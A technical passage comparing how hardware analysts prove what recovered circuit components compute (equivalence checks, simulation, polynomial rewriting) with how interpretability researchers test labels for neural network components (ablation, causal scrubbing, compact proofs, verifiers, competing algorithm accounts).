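Real searches are much larger. A 32-bit word has about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> possible orders, so a counterexample that excludes only one of them barely narrows the search. Gascón and colleagues therefore also count how many outputs each input can affect. The lowest bit of an 8-bit number affects all eight bits of a sum, the next bit affects seven, and so on, so a wire that affects only three outputs cannot be the lowest bit. These counts are signatures, which are properties that stay the same when the wires are reordered.

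The researchers tested 40 problems, half of them true matches, with a limit of one hour each. Their best solver finished 37, but the result depended heavily on small choices. With a different encoding of the orders and the solver's default search settings, the number fell to 29. Of three general-purpose quantified solvers, one solved three problems and the others solved none.

Trying every setting separately can be faster when there are only a few control inputs. On an arithmetic unit with two control inputs, *Simulation Graphs for Reverse Engineering*, by Soeken, Sterin and colleagues, reports a match in 6.9 seconds, while Gascón and colleagues' method took about six minutes. On a circuit with 34 control inputs, trying the settings one by one did not finish within an hour, while the two solvers took 36 seconds.

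### What random tests leave open

Simulation takes much less work than proof and is good at exposing labels that are badly wrong, but it can easily miss rare failures. A label that fails on half of all inputs has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 random tests. But suppose a subcircuit works as an adder except when one of its inputs has a particular 32-bit value. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit values, so a million random tests have only about a 0.02% chance of including that one. A tester would need about three billion tests for an even chance of finding it.

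If a module passes a million tests, we can be 95% confident that its label is wrong on fewer than about three inputs in a million. With 32 input wires, that still allows nearly 13,000 inputs with wrong outputs. This is accurate enough for someone who wants to know roughly what the module does, but not for someone looking for a Trojan, because a competent attacker would choose a trigger that is unlikely to come up in testing.

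When a circuit stores information, even a complete test of its external inputs can miss some of its behaviour. Subramanyan and colleagues planted a Trojan in the 8051 design that sets the arithmetic unit's results to zero after five XOR instructions in a row. Trying every instruction once would not reveal it. An equivalence check that includes the affected gates treats the Trojan's stored count as another input, so the solver can set the count to the value that triggers the Trojan.

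### Choosing the tests well

To reveal the order of the wires, Soeken and colleagues simulate every input pattern with exactly one or two 1s. Relabeling the wires doesn't change this set of patterns, so it works when the order is unknown. A block with 320 inputs has about 51,000 such patterns, out of 2<sup>320</sup> possible inputs.

In an adder, two input wires that each turn on the same output when turned on alone must be bits in the same position of the two numbers. Turning on both produces a carry, which identifies the next output. The software records all the responses in a graph and searches it for the graph of a known component. A copy of the component without extra inverters would produce the same responses, so if the software finds no match, the circuit contains no such copy. A match only identifies a candidate, which still has to be proved.

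The right input patterns depend on the function. A pattern with a single 1 doesn't help with a multiplier, because one of the two numbers is then 0 and so is the product. Soeken and colleagues got several wrong matches for multipliers until they added patterns with a single 0. The final equivalence check took less than a second for every type of component except multipliers. In one test, their software found the correct mapping for a 16-bit multiplier in 0.1 seconds, but the equivalence check had not finished after an hour.

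### Recovering a formula

Ho, Chung and colleagues, in *WolFEx*, do without a library and try to recover a formula for each output word. One of their methods, polynomial rewriting, replaces each gate with ordinary arithmetic on 0 and 1:

- not a = 1 − a
- a AND b = ab
- a OR b = a + b − ab
- a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

A subcircuit that adds two single bits outputs a sum digit, a XOR b, and a carry digit, a AND b. As polynomials, these are a + b − 2ab and ab. The carry counts double because it is the higher digit, so the value of the output word is (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab, which simplifies to a + b. The analyst didn't have to suggest addition beforehand. Because 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, the software can replace any power of a variable with the variable itself, so that each function has only one polynomial. An XOR made of four NAND gates therefore gives the same polynomial as a single XOR gate.

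The result is exact, so it needs no further check, but the intermediate polynomials can become enormous. This happens with comparisons, right shifts, and circuits that discard the highest bits of a result. For example, if a circuit adds two 2-bit numbers and keeps only the lowest two bits of the sum, the polynomial has eight terms instead of four. Ho and colleagues handle discarded bits by ignoring multiples of the appropriate power of 2 (4 in this example), which removes the four extra terms. They have no such remedy for comparisons.

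For those, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a sample of inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a one-bit output is 0 when a 33-bit number is 4 or 6, and 1 when it is 8. The software might propose "greater than 6". An equivalence check then shows that the output is still 0 at 7, and after adding this case to the sample, the software finds the correct rule, "greater than 7". The two rules disagree on one of about 8.6 billion possible values, so random sampling would probably never have revealed the difference.

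Ho and colleagues solved 26 of 30 problems from a 2022 chip-design contest, more than any contestant. But their program accepts a formula if the equivalence check runs out of time without finding a counterexample, so a problem can count as solved even if the formula, which was found from samples, hasn't been proved correct.

Tang and colleagues criticise this practice. Their own system recovered all 30 circuits and established equivalence for each. A language model chooses analyses and suggests formulas, and separate software checks the results, so a wrong suggestion does no harm if the checker is sound. In one circuit that Ho and colleagues could not solve, a proposed formula failed the check. Tests chosen by the language model near a suspicious boundary showed that a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the result, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. The circuit was storing the sum as a signed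 10-bit number, in which the pattern for 512 stands for −512, and the formula passed once it was corrected to reflect this.

These results may not carry over to a whole chip. The contest circuits have no memory, and their input and output words are already grouped and ordered. Karadağ and colleagues point out that Ho and colleagues tested only arithmetic circuits, and so avoided the kinds of logic most likely to cause false detections or very long running times.

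### When two circuits share nothing but their outputs

Proofs are easiest when the two circuits have parts in common. In SAT sweeping, software simulates both circuits to find pairs of internal wires that seem to agree. Starting near the inputs, it proves each pair equivalent and merges the two wires, so later proofs can build on earlier ones and there may be little left to prove at the outputs.

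This fails if the circuits reach the same result by different routes. To add x, y and z, one circuit may compute x + y first and another y + z, so their totals match but their intermediate sums don't. The problem is worse in multipliers because they add many partial products, and engineers have invented many ways to arrange those additions. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes a benchmark of such comparisons, which commonly involve 16-bit multipliers. Neither the baseline solver nor a solver specialised for the task solved any of the four validation problems. A computer could still simulate all 4.3 billion combinations of two 16-bit inputs, but two 32-bit inputs have too many combinations to simulate.

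*ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by choosing a better reference. It uses a library of multipliers with different internal arrangements, each proved correct in advance by algebra. A graph neural network predicts which arrangement the unknown multiplier uses, and a SAT solver compares that multiplier with the library's version. The two circuits now have many internal wires in common. In the paper's tests, this method was about 13 times faster than earlier work that combined SAT solving with algebra. The network's structural prediction may be wrong, but an error can only slow the proof or prevent it, and can't make a false label pass.

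### What a proof takes for granted

Even a completed proof may not fully determine the mapping. Swapping the lowest bits of two numbers never changes their sum, and the same is true at every other position. An 8-bit adder therefore has 128 equally valid ways to divide its 16 input wires into two numbers. The analyst knows that the subcircuit adds, but needs other evidence to tell which wires belong together. On many FPGAs, the elements that handle carries have numbered pins, which Narayanan and colleagues use to put the bits in order. To work out which bits form each number, they suggest grouping the flip-flops that supply the inputs.

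The proof also concerns the recovered netlist, which may differ from the chip. Suppose an analyst checks a 32-bit adder and finds that 31 positions have the correct carry function, ab + ac + bc, while one computes only ab + ac. The software that read the chip images may have missed the gate for bc, or someone may have deliberately left that gate out of the chip. The solver will correctly report in either case that the recovered subcircuit is not an adder, and the analyst can find out which happened only by examining the silicon again.

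## Testing what a neural component computes

When a solver proves that a subcircuit performs addition, the proof covers every possible input. Interpretability researchers usually test only a sample of inputs and report an average, and their few proofs do not establish everything that an equivalence check does.

### Why exact equality rarely applies

An equivalence check looks for a single input on which two outputs differ. For a neural component, such an input almost always exists, so finding one means little. Activations are continuous, and training rarely produces the exact weights that a tidy function would need. A neuron that outputs 5.003 for 2 + 3 fails the hardware test for an adder, although most people would call it one. Palumbo and colleagues consider equality on every input far too strong a requirement in practice, so their axioms permit some error. The axioms still work only for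 discrete values, so the comparison covers the network's top choice but not the scores that determine it.

Test inputs are also harder to choose for a language model than for an adder. The label "8-bit adder" covers all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. A language model accepts any string of tokens, including gibberish that nobody will ever type, and the label "induction head" doesn't specify which strings it covers. The score therefore depends on which strings the researcher chooses to test.

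An average can hide cases where a label is wrong. Suppose a component receives two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 10, and a researcher labels it "adds a and b". The component does add them, but its output never exceeds 18, even when the sum does.

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Label exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values of a and b | 100% | 98% | 0.013 |
| Both a and b above 9 | 1% | 0% | 1 |

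The label is wrong for every input where both numbers exceed 9, even though the average error is only 0.013 on sums that average 10. With a tolerance of 0.5, the label still fails on seven eighths of those inputs. If the researcher's test data rarely contain two large numbers, the reported agreement could be even higher than 98%.

### Verbal descriptions

The weakest tests compare a description in words with the text on which a neuron is active. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. To score each description, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from the description and measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activity on ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was especially active and five chosen at random.

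Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a set of words and phrases. They had a language model list 20 examples that fitted the description, put each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron became active. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

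On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also on part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, higher scores from GPT-4 were not associated with better results.

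Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring can reveal the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If it doesn't, the label can get a perfect score. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

They also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions suggested. If a neuron represents years, then copying its activity from "The year after 2000 is" into the model's run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, sets of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 scores changed answers about as often as random sets, and on no task did replacing a single neuron's activity have the predicted effect. Inaccurate descriptions only partly explain these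 results. Sets of neurons whose measured activity tracked the concept had much larger effects, but these sets contained hundreds of neurons, so single neurons may be the wrong unit.

Descriptions written in ordinary language are also hard to refute. One reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether the description would be wrong if the neuron were active on a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly vague. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better.

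More recently, researchers have judged explanations by whether they predict the result of an experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to see what changes that behaviour. They then had AI agents predict the outcomes of these edits. Agents with tools for reading a model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. This shows that information from inside a model can look relevant without improving predictions. The experiments concern the behaviour of whole models, so they don't show that any particular component has the wrong label.

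### Ablation and patching

Ablation and patching are better at showing that a component matters than at showing what it computes. If ablating a component ruins a model's addition, the component may do the adding, or it may only pass one of the numbers to the part that does. Patching narrows the choice because the researcher can predict from each label which wrong answer should appear. But it tests the label only on the pairs of inputs that the researcher tries.

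Even a series of interventions can support a false explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Stander and colleagues had explained such networks in terms of cosets, certain families of rearrangements, and tested their explanation with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where they knew the explanation could not be true, and the results again favored it. They suggest that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

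### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a more systematic test, in which researchers make every swap of activity that ought to be harmless if their hypothesis is true. (Geiger (2025) expresses both this method and ordinary patching in terms of causal abstraction.)

In one of its examples, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D combines the two checks with an OR. Component C and the third number do not affect the result.

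The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activity should be interchangeable between the two inputs. The second and third numbers shouldn't affect A, so A can receive them from any input. D's activity should also be interchangeable between the two inputs, because at least one check succeeds in each. C's activity can come from any input.

The procedure begins at the output and works backwards. For each component that matters under the hypothesis, it picks a random input that matches the original input in whatever the component supposedly represents, then does the same for the components that feed into that one. Components that supposedly don't matter get their activity from another random input. By the end, the network's answer may depend on activity from many different inputs. If the network still performs as well as before, the hypothesis passes the test.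 Researchers can start with a broad hypothesis and make it more specific while checking the score, as Redwood Research did for induction heads in a two-layer model.

This test is much stricter than a single ablation, since it tests at once everything the hypothesis leaves out. But it checks only whether a component groups the inputs correctly. The labels "greater than 3" and "3 or less" sort numbers into the same two groups, so they allow the same swaps and the test can't distinguish them. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test doesn't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

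A vague hypothesis can also score well just because it is vague. If a researcher proposes that every detail of the input matters to every component, no swaps are possible and the score is perfect. A score therefore means little unless we know how much the hypothesis rules out. The score is also an average, so swaps that happen to improve some answers can offset swaps that worsen others.

### States the network never enters

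A common objection to all these interventions is that they put the network into states it never enters on its own. If the answer then doesn't change as the label predicts, the label may be false, or the later layers may just be malfunctioning because the activity is unlike any that occurred in training. An answer that does change as predicted can also mislead, because the unusual state may have activated a mechanism that plays no part in normal operation.

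How serious this is depends on the replacement activity. The component's activity may never be zero, and the average is often no better. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half, its average is 5, a value it never has. Redwood Research therefore recommends using the component's activity on another real input, chosen at random. They argue that when people say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input, and that later layers may still need its activity to stay within the normal range. Activity from a random input stays within that range but removes the information.

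Each component then has a natural value, but the combination may still be unnatural. In the example with three numbers, A may use activity from one input, B from a second and C from a third, and perhaps no real input produces all three together. Causal scrubbing makes as many swaps as the hypothesis permits, so it is likely to produce many such mixtures.

Chip analysts can have a similar problem when a solver picks a combination of flip-flop values that the chip never reaches, because the resulting counterexample may be irrelevant to how the chip behaves. But the gate library specifies each gate's output for every combination of inputs, so the analyst at least knows that the computed output is correct for that state. A neural component has no such specification. It was shaped only by the states that came up during training, so its behaviour in other states may be very weak evidence of what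 it normally does.

### Writing the function by hand

If researchers know what a component computes, they should be able to write a replacement for it. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues did this for the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They studied how its early layers combine edges into lines and lines into curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to do the same. Their artificial detectors responded to curves much as the learned ones did. Ablating the learned detectors lowered InceptionV1's accuracy, and putting the artificial ones in their place recovered part of the loss.

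Ablation alone would have shown only that these neurons mattered. The replacement also shows that the proposed function can reproduce at least part of what they do, and writing a replacement requires deciding exactly what the label means. The accuracy it failed to restore gives a rough measure of what the label leaves out, but doesn't show where the failures are. In the invented example above, a replacement that always computed a + b would agree with the original component on 98% of inputs and still be wrong on every input in one corner.

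Sharkey and colleagues list hand-written replacements among the ways to validate a description. They also advise researchers to test what a description predicts in new situations, for example with other components missing or on inputs where the network fails. They further recommend trying the method on networks whose mechanisms are already known and checking whether the explanation helps with a practical task. In effect, they advise collecting several kinds of evidence, since they know of no single test that would settle whether a description is correct.

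### Compact proofs of model performance

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee how accurate the network is without running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single attention head and no ordinary neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to.

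To build such a proof, the researchers write a program that reads a network's weights and returns a percentage. They then prove that, for any network with this architecture, the percentage never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A program that always returns 0% would qualify, and so would one that runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The researchers want a high percentage with much less computation than running every input, which requires understanding the network.

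One shortcut covers inputs of four different numbers, such as 12, 31, 50 and 40. The researchers prove that the network must get this input right if it is right on certain simpler inputs that contain only the largest number (50), the last number (40) and at most one of the other two. Where their explanation doesn't determine a value, the program has to assume the least favourable one.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
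|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the head works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows rest on nearly the same understanding of the network, but one guarantee is twice as high as the other, so a low guarantee may reflect a clumsy proof rather than a bad explanation. The researchers also found that worst-case errors grow quickly when combined. They could approximate each of three matrices involved in attention with little error, but when they assumed the worst about how those errors interacted, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They expect that many networks may have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. That would be a serious obstacle in models with dozens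 of layers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. Inaccuracy weakens the proof's guarantee, and complexity makes the proof longer.

Wu and colleagues used the method on their networks for combining rearrangements, and their proof comes closer to an equivalence check than any other test described here. They build an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. They calculate how far the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's score in this network, then put a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the right answer must also score highest in the real network. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the lead is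 larger than the most it could be reduced.

Out of 100 networks, 45 got a guarantee of at least 95%, and most of the others got one near 0%. The researchers found that many of the networks that failed did depart from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it required. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% every time. Wu and colleagues don't take this as a refutation, because cosets do capture part of what the networks do and a better proof might have used them to get a higher guarantee.

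This task has only 14,400 possible inputs. A computer can run them all in 2.2 seconds, so the proof, which takes 0.75 seconds, isn't needed to measure the networks' accuracy. The proof is useful as evidence for the explanation, because a false explanation would be very unlikely to produce a network whose scores stay that close to the real ones on nearly every input.

### Guarantees from neural network verifiers

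Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some region. Engineers mostly use them to show that tiny changes to an image can't change how a network classifies it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to prove that a neural circuit agrees with the full network:

for every z in Z:  |f<sub>C</sub>(z) − f<sub>G</sub>(z)| ≤ δ

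Here f<sub>G</sub>(z) is the full network's score for the correct answer on image z, and f<sub>C</sub>(z) is the same score when everything outside the neural circuit is set to zero. Z contains every image that differs from one of three chosen images by at most ε in every pixel. The tolerance δ is the largest score difference the researchers accept.

The researchers connected the network and the neural circuit to a shared input and used the verifier to search Z for an image on which their scores differed by more than δ. This is the same idea as a miter, with subtraction in place of the hardware version's XOR gates (the comparison is an inference). Each query had a 45-second limit, after which the result was "unknown".

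To find a neural circuit, the researchers started with the whole network and went through its components one by one, removing a component only if the guarantee still held without it. For comparison, they ran the same search with a simpler check that covered only the three images themselves. They then used the verifier to test whether the resulting neural circuits also agreed with the network on nearby images.

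| Network's task | Components | Size, checked on three images | Share that also agreed nearby | Size, with proof | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

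(A filter is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image. The steering network outputs a number, so there the researchers compared the outputs directly.)

The simpler search took well under a second, but most of the neural circuits it found disagreed with the network on some inputs very close to the images used to find them. Neural circuits found with proofs didn't have this problem and needed only a few more components. For digits, however, when the researchers widened the guaranteed region from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.05, the average neural circuit grew to 29 of the network's 31 neurons. A guarantee over a wide region may be possible only for a neural circuit that includes nearly the whole network and therefore explains little.

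These networks are also tiny. The one for digits has about 10,500 parameters, while GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion. Each proof covers only inputs close to three images. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers are improving quickly but are still too limited for state-of-the-art models.

The same method can partly answer the objection about unnatural states. The researchers let the components outside the neural circuit take any combination of values that they would have on some image in a region, instead of fixing them at zero, and proved that the scores still agreed. The outside components then always have values that can occur together, although these may not fit the image that the neural circuit is processing. Between a third and two thirds of the neural circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test, depending on the network.

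Hadad and colleagues also show why a neural circuit can contain useless parts even if removing any single component breaks it. Suppose three components output y, x and x, and the network combines them with XOR. The two copies of x cancel, so the result is y. Removing one copy makes the result wrong, but removing both leaves it correct. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore stop before finding the smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the guarantee covers nearby images and a wide enough range of values for the components outside the circuit. Under those conditions, adding a component never breaks a circuit that already works.

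Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something else, namely that a search would have found the same neural circuit with slightly different examples. They run the search many times, each time deleting every example with probability p, and keep only the components that appear in more than a share τ of the runs. With a stated level of confidence, their decision about each of these components would survive r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

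r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For example, with p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Because the method treats the search as a black box and needs no verifier, it works on larger models, including GPT-2 Small. There it produced neural circuits with up to 80% fewer connections that were at least as accurate. However, a search that always makes the same mistake would also get the guarantee, so the guarantee shows that a result is stable but not that it is correct.

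### What carries over from hardware proof

None of these works compares its method with an equivalence check on a chip, so the comparison here is inference. The miter carries over best, along with the practice of reporting "unknown" when time runs out. But in hardware, one side of the miter is the reference function, whereas Hadad and colleagues compare a neural circuit with the network it came from, so their proof involves no named function. They show that 16 neurons can replace 31 on certain images, which doesn't require knowing what the 16 neurons do. In hardware terms, they have proved that a component's boundary is well placed but haven't labeled the component. Wu and colleagues do test an explanation, but only for networks small enough to run on every input.

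The use of counterexamples carries over only partly from hardware to neural networks. If a SAT solver finds inputs on which an adder fails, the chip could receive those inputs. A verifier that searches a continuous region of a network's inputs may return an image with faint noise that no camera would produce, and someone then has to decide whether the failure matters. When a compact proof fails, it gives only a low guaranteed accuracy and no counterexample.

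The most serious drawback of approximate labels is that their errors can add up when the labels are combined. An analyst who has proved that a subcircuit is an adder can treat it as one in the analysis of the whole chip without introducing any error, and can do the same for any number of proven subcircuits. If each step in a description of a neural network is wrong on up to 4% of inputs, a ten-step description could be wrong on up to 40% of inputs, and a 25-step description could be wrong on all of them. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test the steps together, and they point out that a well-known analysis of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues tested its steps only separately.

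## Ruling out other labels

A label that passes a test may still be the wrong choice, because another label might pass too. In hardware, an equivalence check removes most of this doubt by excluding every label that predicts a different output. Analysts must still choose between labels that describe the same gates in different terms. Interpretability researchers seldom have such a strong check, so their evidence often fits several accounts of what a component does.

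### Several labels for the same gates

A search for controllers by their feedback loops also finds counters. A counter is a finite state machine, so "state machine" is a true label for it, but a less informative one. The stricter counter check described earlier can establish that a circuit is a counter, but it can't show whether the circuit controls anything. A counter that steps a device through a fixed sequence of operations is also that device's controller, and an analyst discovers this only by following the counter's outputs to see what they switch.

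Multiplexers and memories overlap similarly. A memory's read logic uses an address to pick one stored value out of many, which is what a multiplexer does on a smaller scale. When Subramanyan and colleagues analysed the 8051 microcontroller, one algorithm correctly labelled many gates as multiplexers, and another correctly labelled the same gates as part of a memory. The algorithms run independently, and on some larger designs they propose tens of thousands of modules, too many for a person to sort through.

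### Choosing labels that don't overlap

Subramanyan and colleagues make the choice with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each proposed module i has S<sub>i</sub> gates and a variable x<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the software keeps the module and 0 if it drops it. The software then solves this problem:

maximise S<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + S<sub>M</sub>x<sub>M</sub>

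such that, for every gate, the variables of all the modules that contain it add up to at most 1.

Suppose a memory has 40 gates and a multiplexer that chooses between two 5-bit words has 16 (the sizes are invented). The multiplexer consists of five three-gate slices, one for each bit, and an inverter they all share. Two of the slices also belong to the memory. If the program must keep or drop whole modules, it can't keep both, so it keeps the memory, which has more gates. The other three slices and the inverter then have no label, even though no other module contains them.

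The researchers therefore let the program divide modules that consist of independent slices. In the example, let m be 1 if the program keeps the memory, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>5</sub> be 1 for each slice it keeps, and z be 1 if it keeps any of the multiplexer, including the inverter. The program now maximises

40m + z + 3(s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub> + s<sub>4</sub> + s<sub>5</sub>)

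Slices 4 and 5 lie in the memory, so m + s<sub>4</sub> and m + s<sub>5</sub> can each be at most 1. The program can keep a slice only if z is 1. It must keep either no slices or at least two, which prevents very small modules.

| Selection | Gates covered |
|---|---|
| The whole multiplexer | 16 |
| The memory | 40 |
| The memory, slices 1 to 3 and the inverter | 40 + 9 + 1 = 50 |

Another version of the program looks for the fewest modules that cover a chosen number of gates, which gives the analyst less to read. With a target of 40 gates, it would keep only the memory.

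Neither version tests whether a label is true. Suppose another algorithm wrongly proposes a 45-gate module that shares one gate with the memory and none with the multiplexer. The program would drop the memory and keep both the false module and the whole multiplexer, because together they cover 61 gates. In practice, many candidates have already passed some functional check, so the program often chooses between true labels.

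Even then, the selection may drop a label that the analyst needed. In one experiment, the researchers added a Trojan to the design of a voting machine. After a secret sequence of seven key presses, the machine gave every later vote to one chosen candidate. An important clue was an extra multiplexer that switched between the voter's choice and a stored value. If such a multiplexer overlapped a larger module, its label could be missing from the final list. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore also report the labels from before the selection.

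Limiting each part to one label would presumably work even less well for neural networks, because a polysemantic neuron may need several labels at once.

### Two algorithms with the same answers

Unlike most hardware labels, labels in neural networks often specify which algorithm the network is thought to use, and correct answers don't show which one it actually uses.

Zhong and colleagues report two algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, in small transformers that add numbers modulo 59. The algorithms are easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers on the circle, so 1 and 3 give the angle of 4.

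The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 1 and 3, which add up to 4, that point lies in the direction of 2. On a clock, 8 and 8 also add up to 4, and their midpoint is 8, directly opposite 2. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can compute the sum from the midpoint's line.

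This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't identify the sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with all of them.

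Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish the algorithms, but the scores behind the answers do. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, a possible answer c to a + b gets these scores from a single circle:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock score for the right answer is always 1, but the Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the 12-hour clock, the Pizza score is 1 for 8 + 8, about 0.87 for 1 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7.

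In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, someone might have taken 75% as decent support for the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, this network got 0.17, while one with ordinary attention got 0.85, as expected for the Clock. The two algorithms don't cover every case. Some networks seemed to mix them, and only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all.

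Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. They grouped neurons that use the same circle and examined the total input to each neuron, in networks they trained and in two published by Zhong and colleagues. The inputs in each group should form a circle if the network adds angles before the neurons, and fill a disc if it averages positions. The inputs filled a disc in both published networks, including the one that was supposed to be a Clock. The neurons in both were also most active when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which had seemed to be a sign of the Pizza.

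Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock's circle can't appear at this stage if each neuron simply adds one wave that depends on a and another that depends on b, under some assumptions about how the waves line up. The neurons in hundreds of trained networks nearly fit this description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proposed a single abstract algorithm for the various architectures.

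Both findings may be correct, because the two groups emphasised different parts of the computation. The two published networks have clearly different scores but nearly the same inputs to their neurons. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how much of the computation counts as the algorithm.

### Two accounts of the same kind of network

Researchers have also disagreed about the networks described earlier, which have the same architecture and the same task of combining two rearrangements of five objects into one.

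Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. For suitable matrices, called representations, the product is the matrix of the combined rearrangement. The network then compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer, and the correct answer scores highest.

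Four kinds of evidence supported the account. The output scores correlated with the scores the account predicts. The first and last layers seemed to work as lookup tables for the matrices, and the neurons in between seemed to compute the product. Ablating the parts that are important under the account damaged performance, while ablating the rest did not.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the network doesn't multiply matrices, except in one very simple case. In their account, each neuron helps check a property of the result, such as whether object 1 ends up in position 5. The rearrangements that share such a property form a coset.

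To make this check, a neuron adds two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the first rearrangement moves object 1 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the second rearrangement moves the object in position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to position 5.

Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to position 2, which adds 2 to the sum. If the second moves position 2 to position 5, it adds −2, so the sum is 0 and object 1 ends up in position 5. If the second moves position 4 to position 5 instead, it adds 2, so the sum is 4 and the neuron is active, which indicates that object 1 is not in position 5. The neuron also outputs 0 when the sum is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. Twenty-five such checks, one for each object and position, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

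Stander and colleagues then reviewed the evidence for the matrix account and considered the ablations equally consistent with cosets. The output scores also fit both accounts, because counting the cosets that two rearrangements share gives scores that correlate with the matrix account's predictions. They couldn't find the lookup tables or the matrix products, except in the simple case where each matrix is a single number indicating whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

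Deciding between the coset and matrix accounts required an experiment for which they predict different results. If the coset account is right, a neuron loses information when it turns negative sums into 0, and it should work better if it outputs their absolute value instead, turning −4 into 4, for example. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss, a measure of error, fell to less than a millionth of its previous value. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. The result is good evidence against the matrix account as stated, but it doesn't show that the coset account is complete. As reported earlier, Wu and colleagues found that the coset interventions gave similar results on a network that couldn't work as the coset account says.

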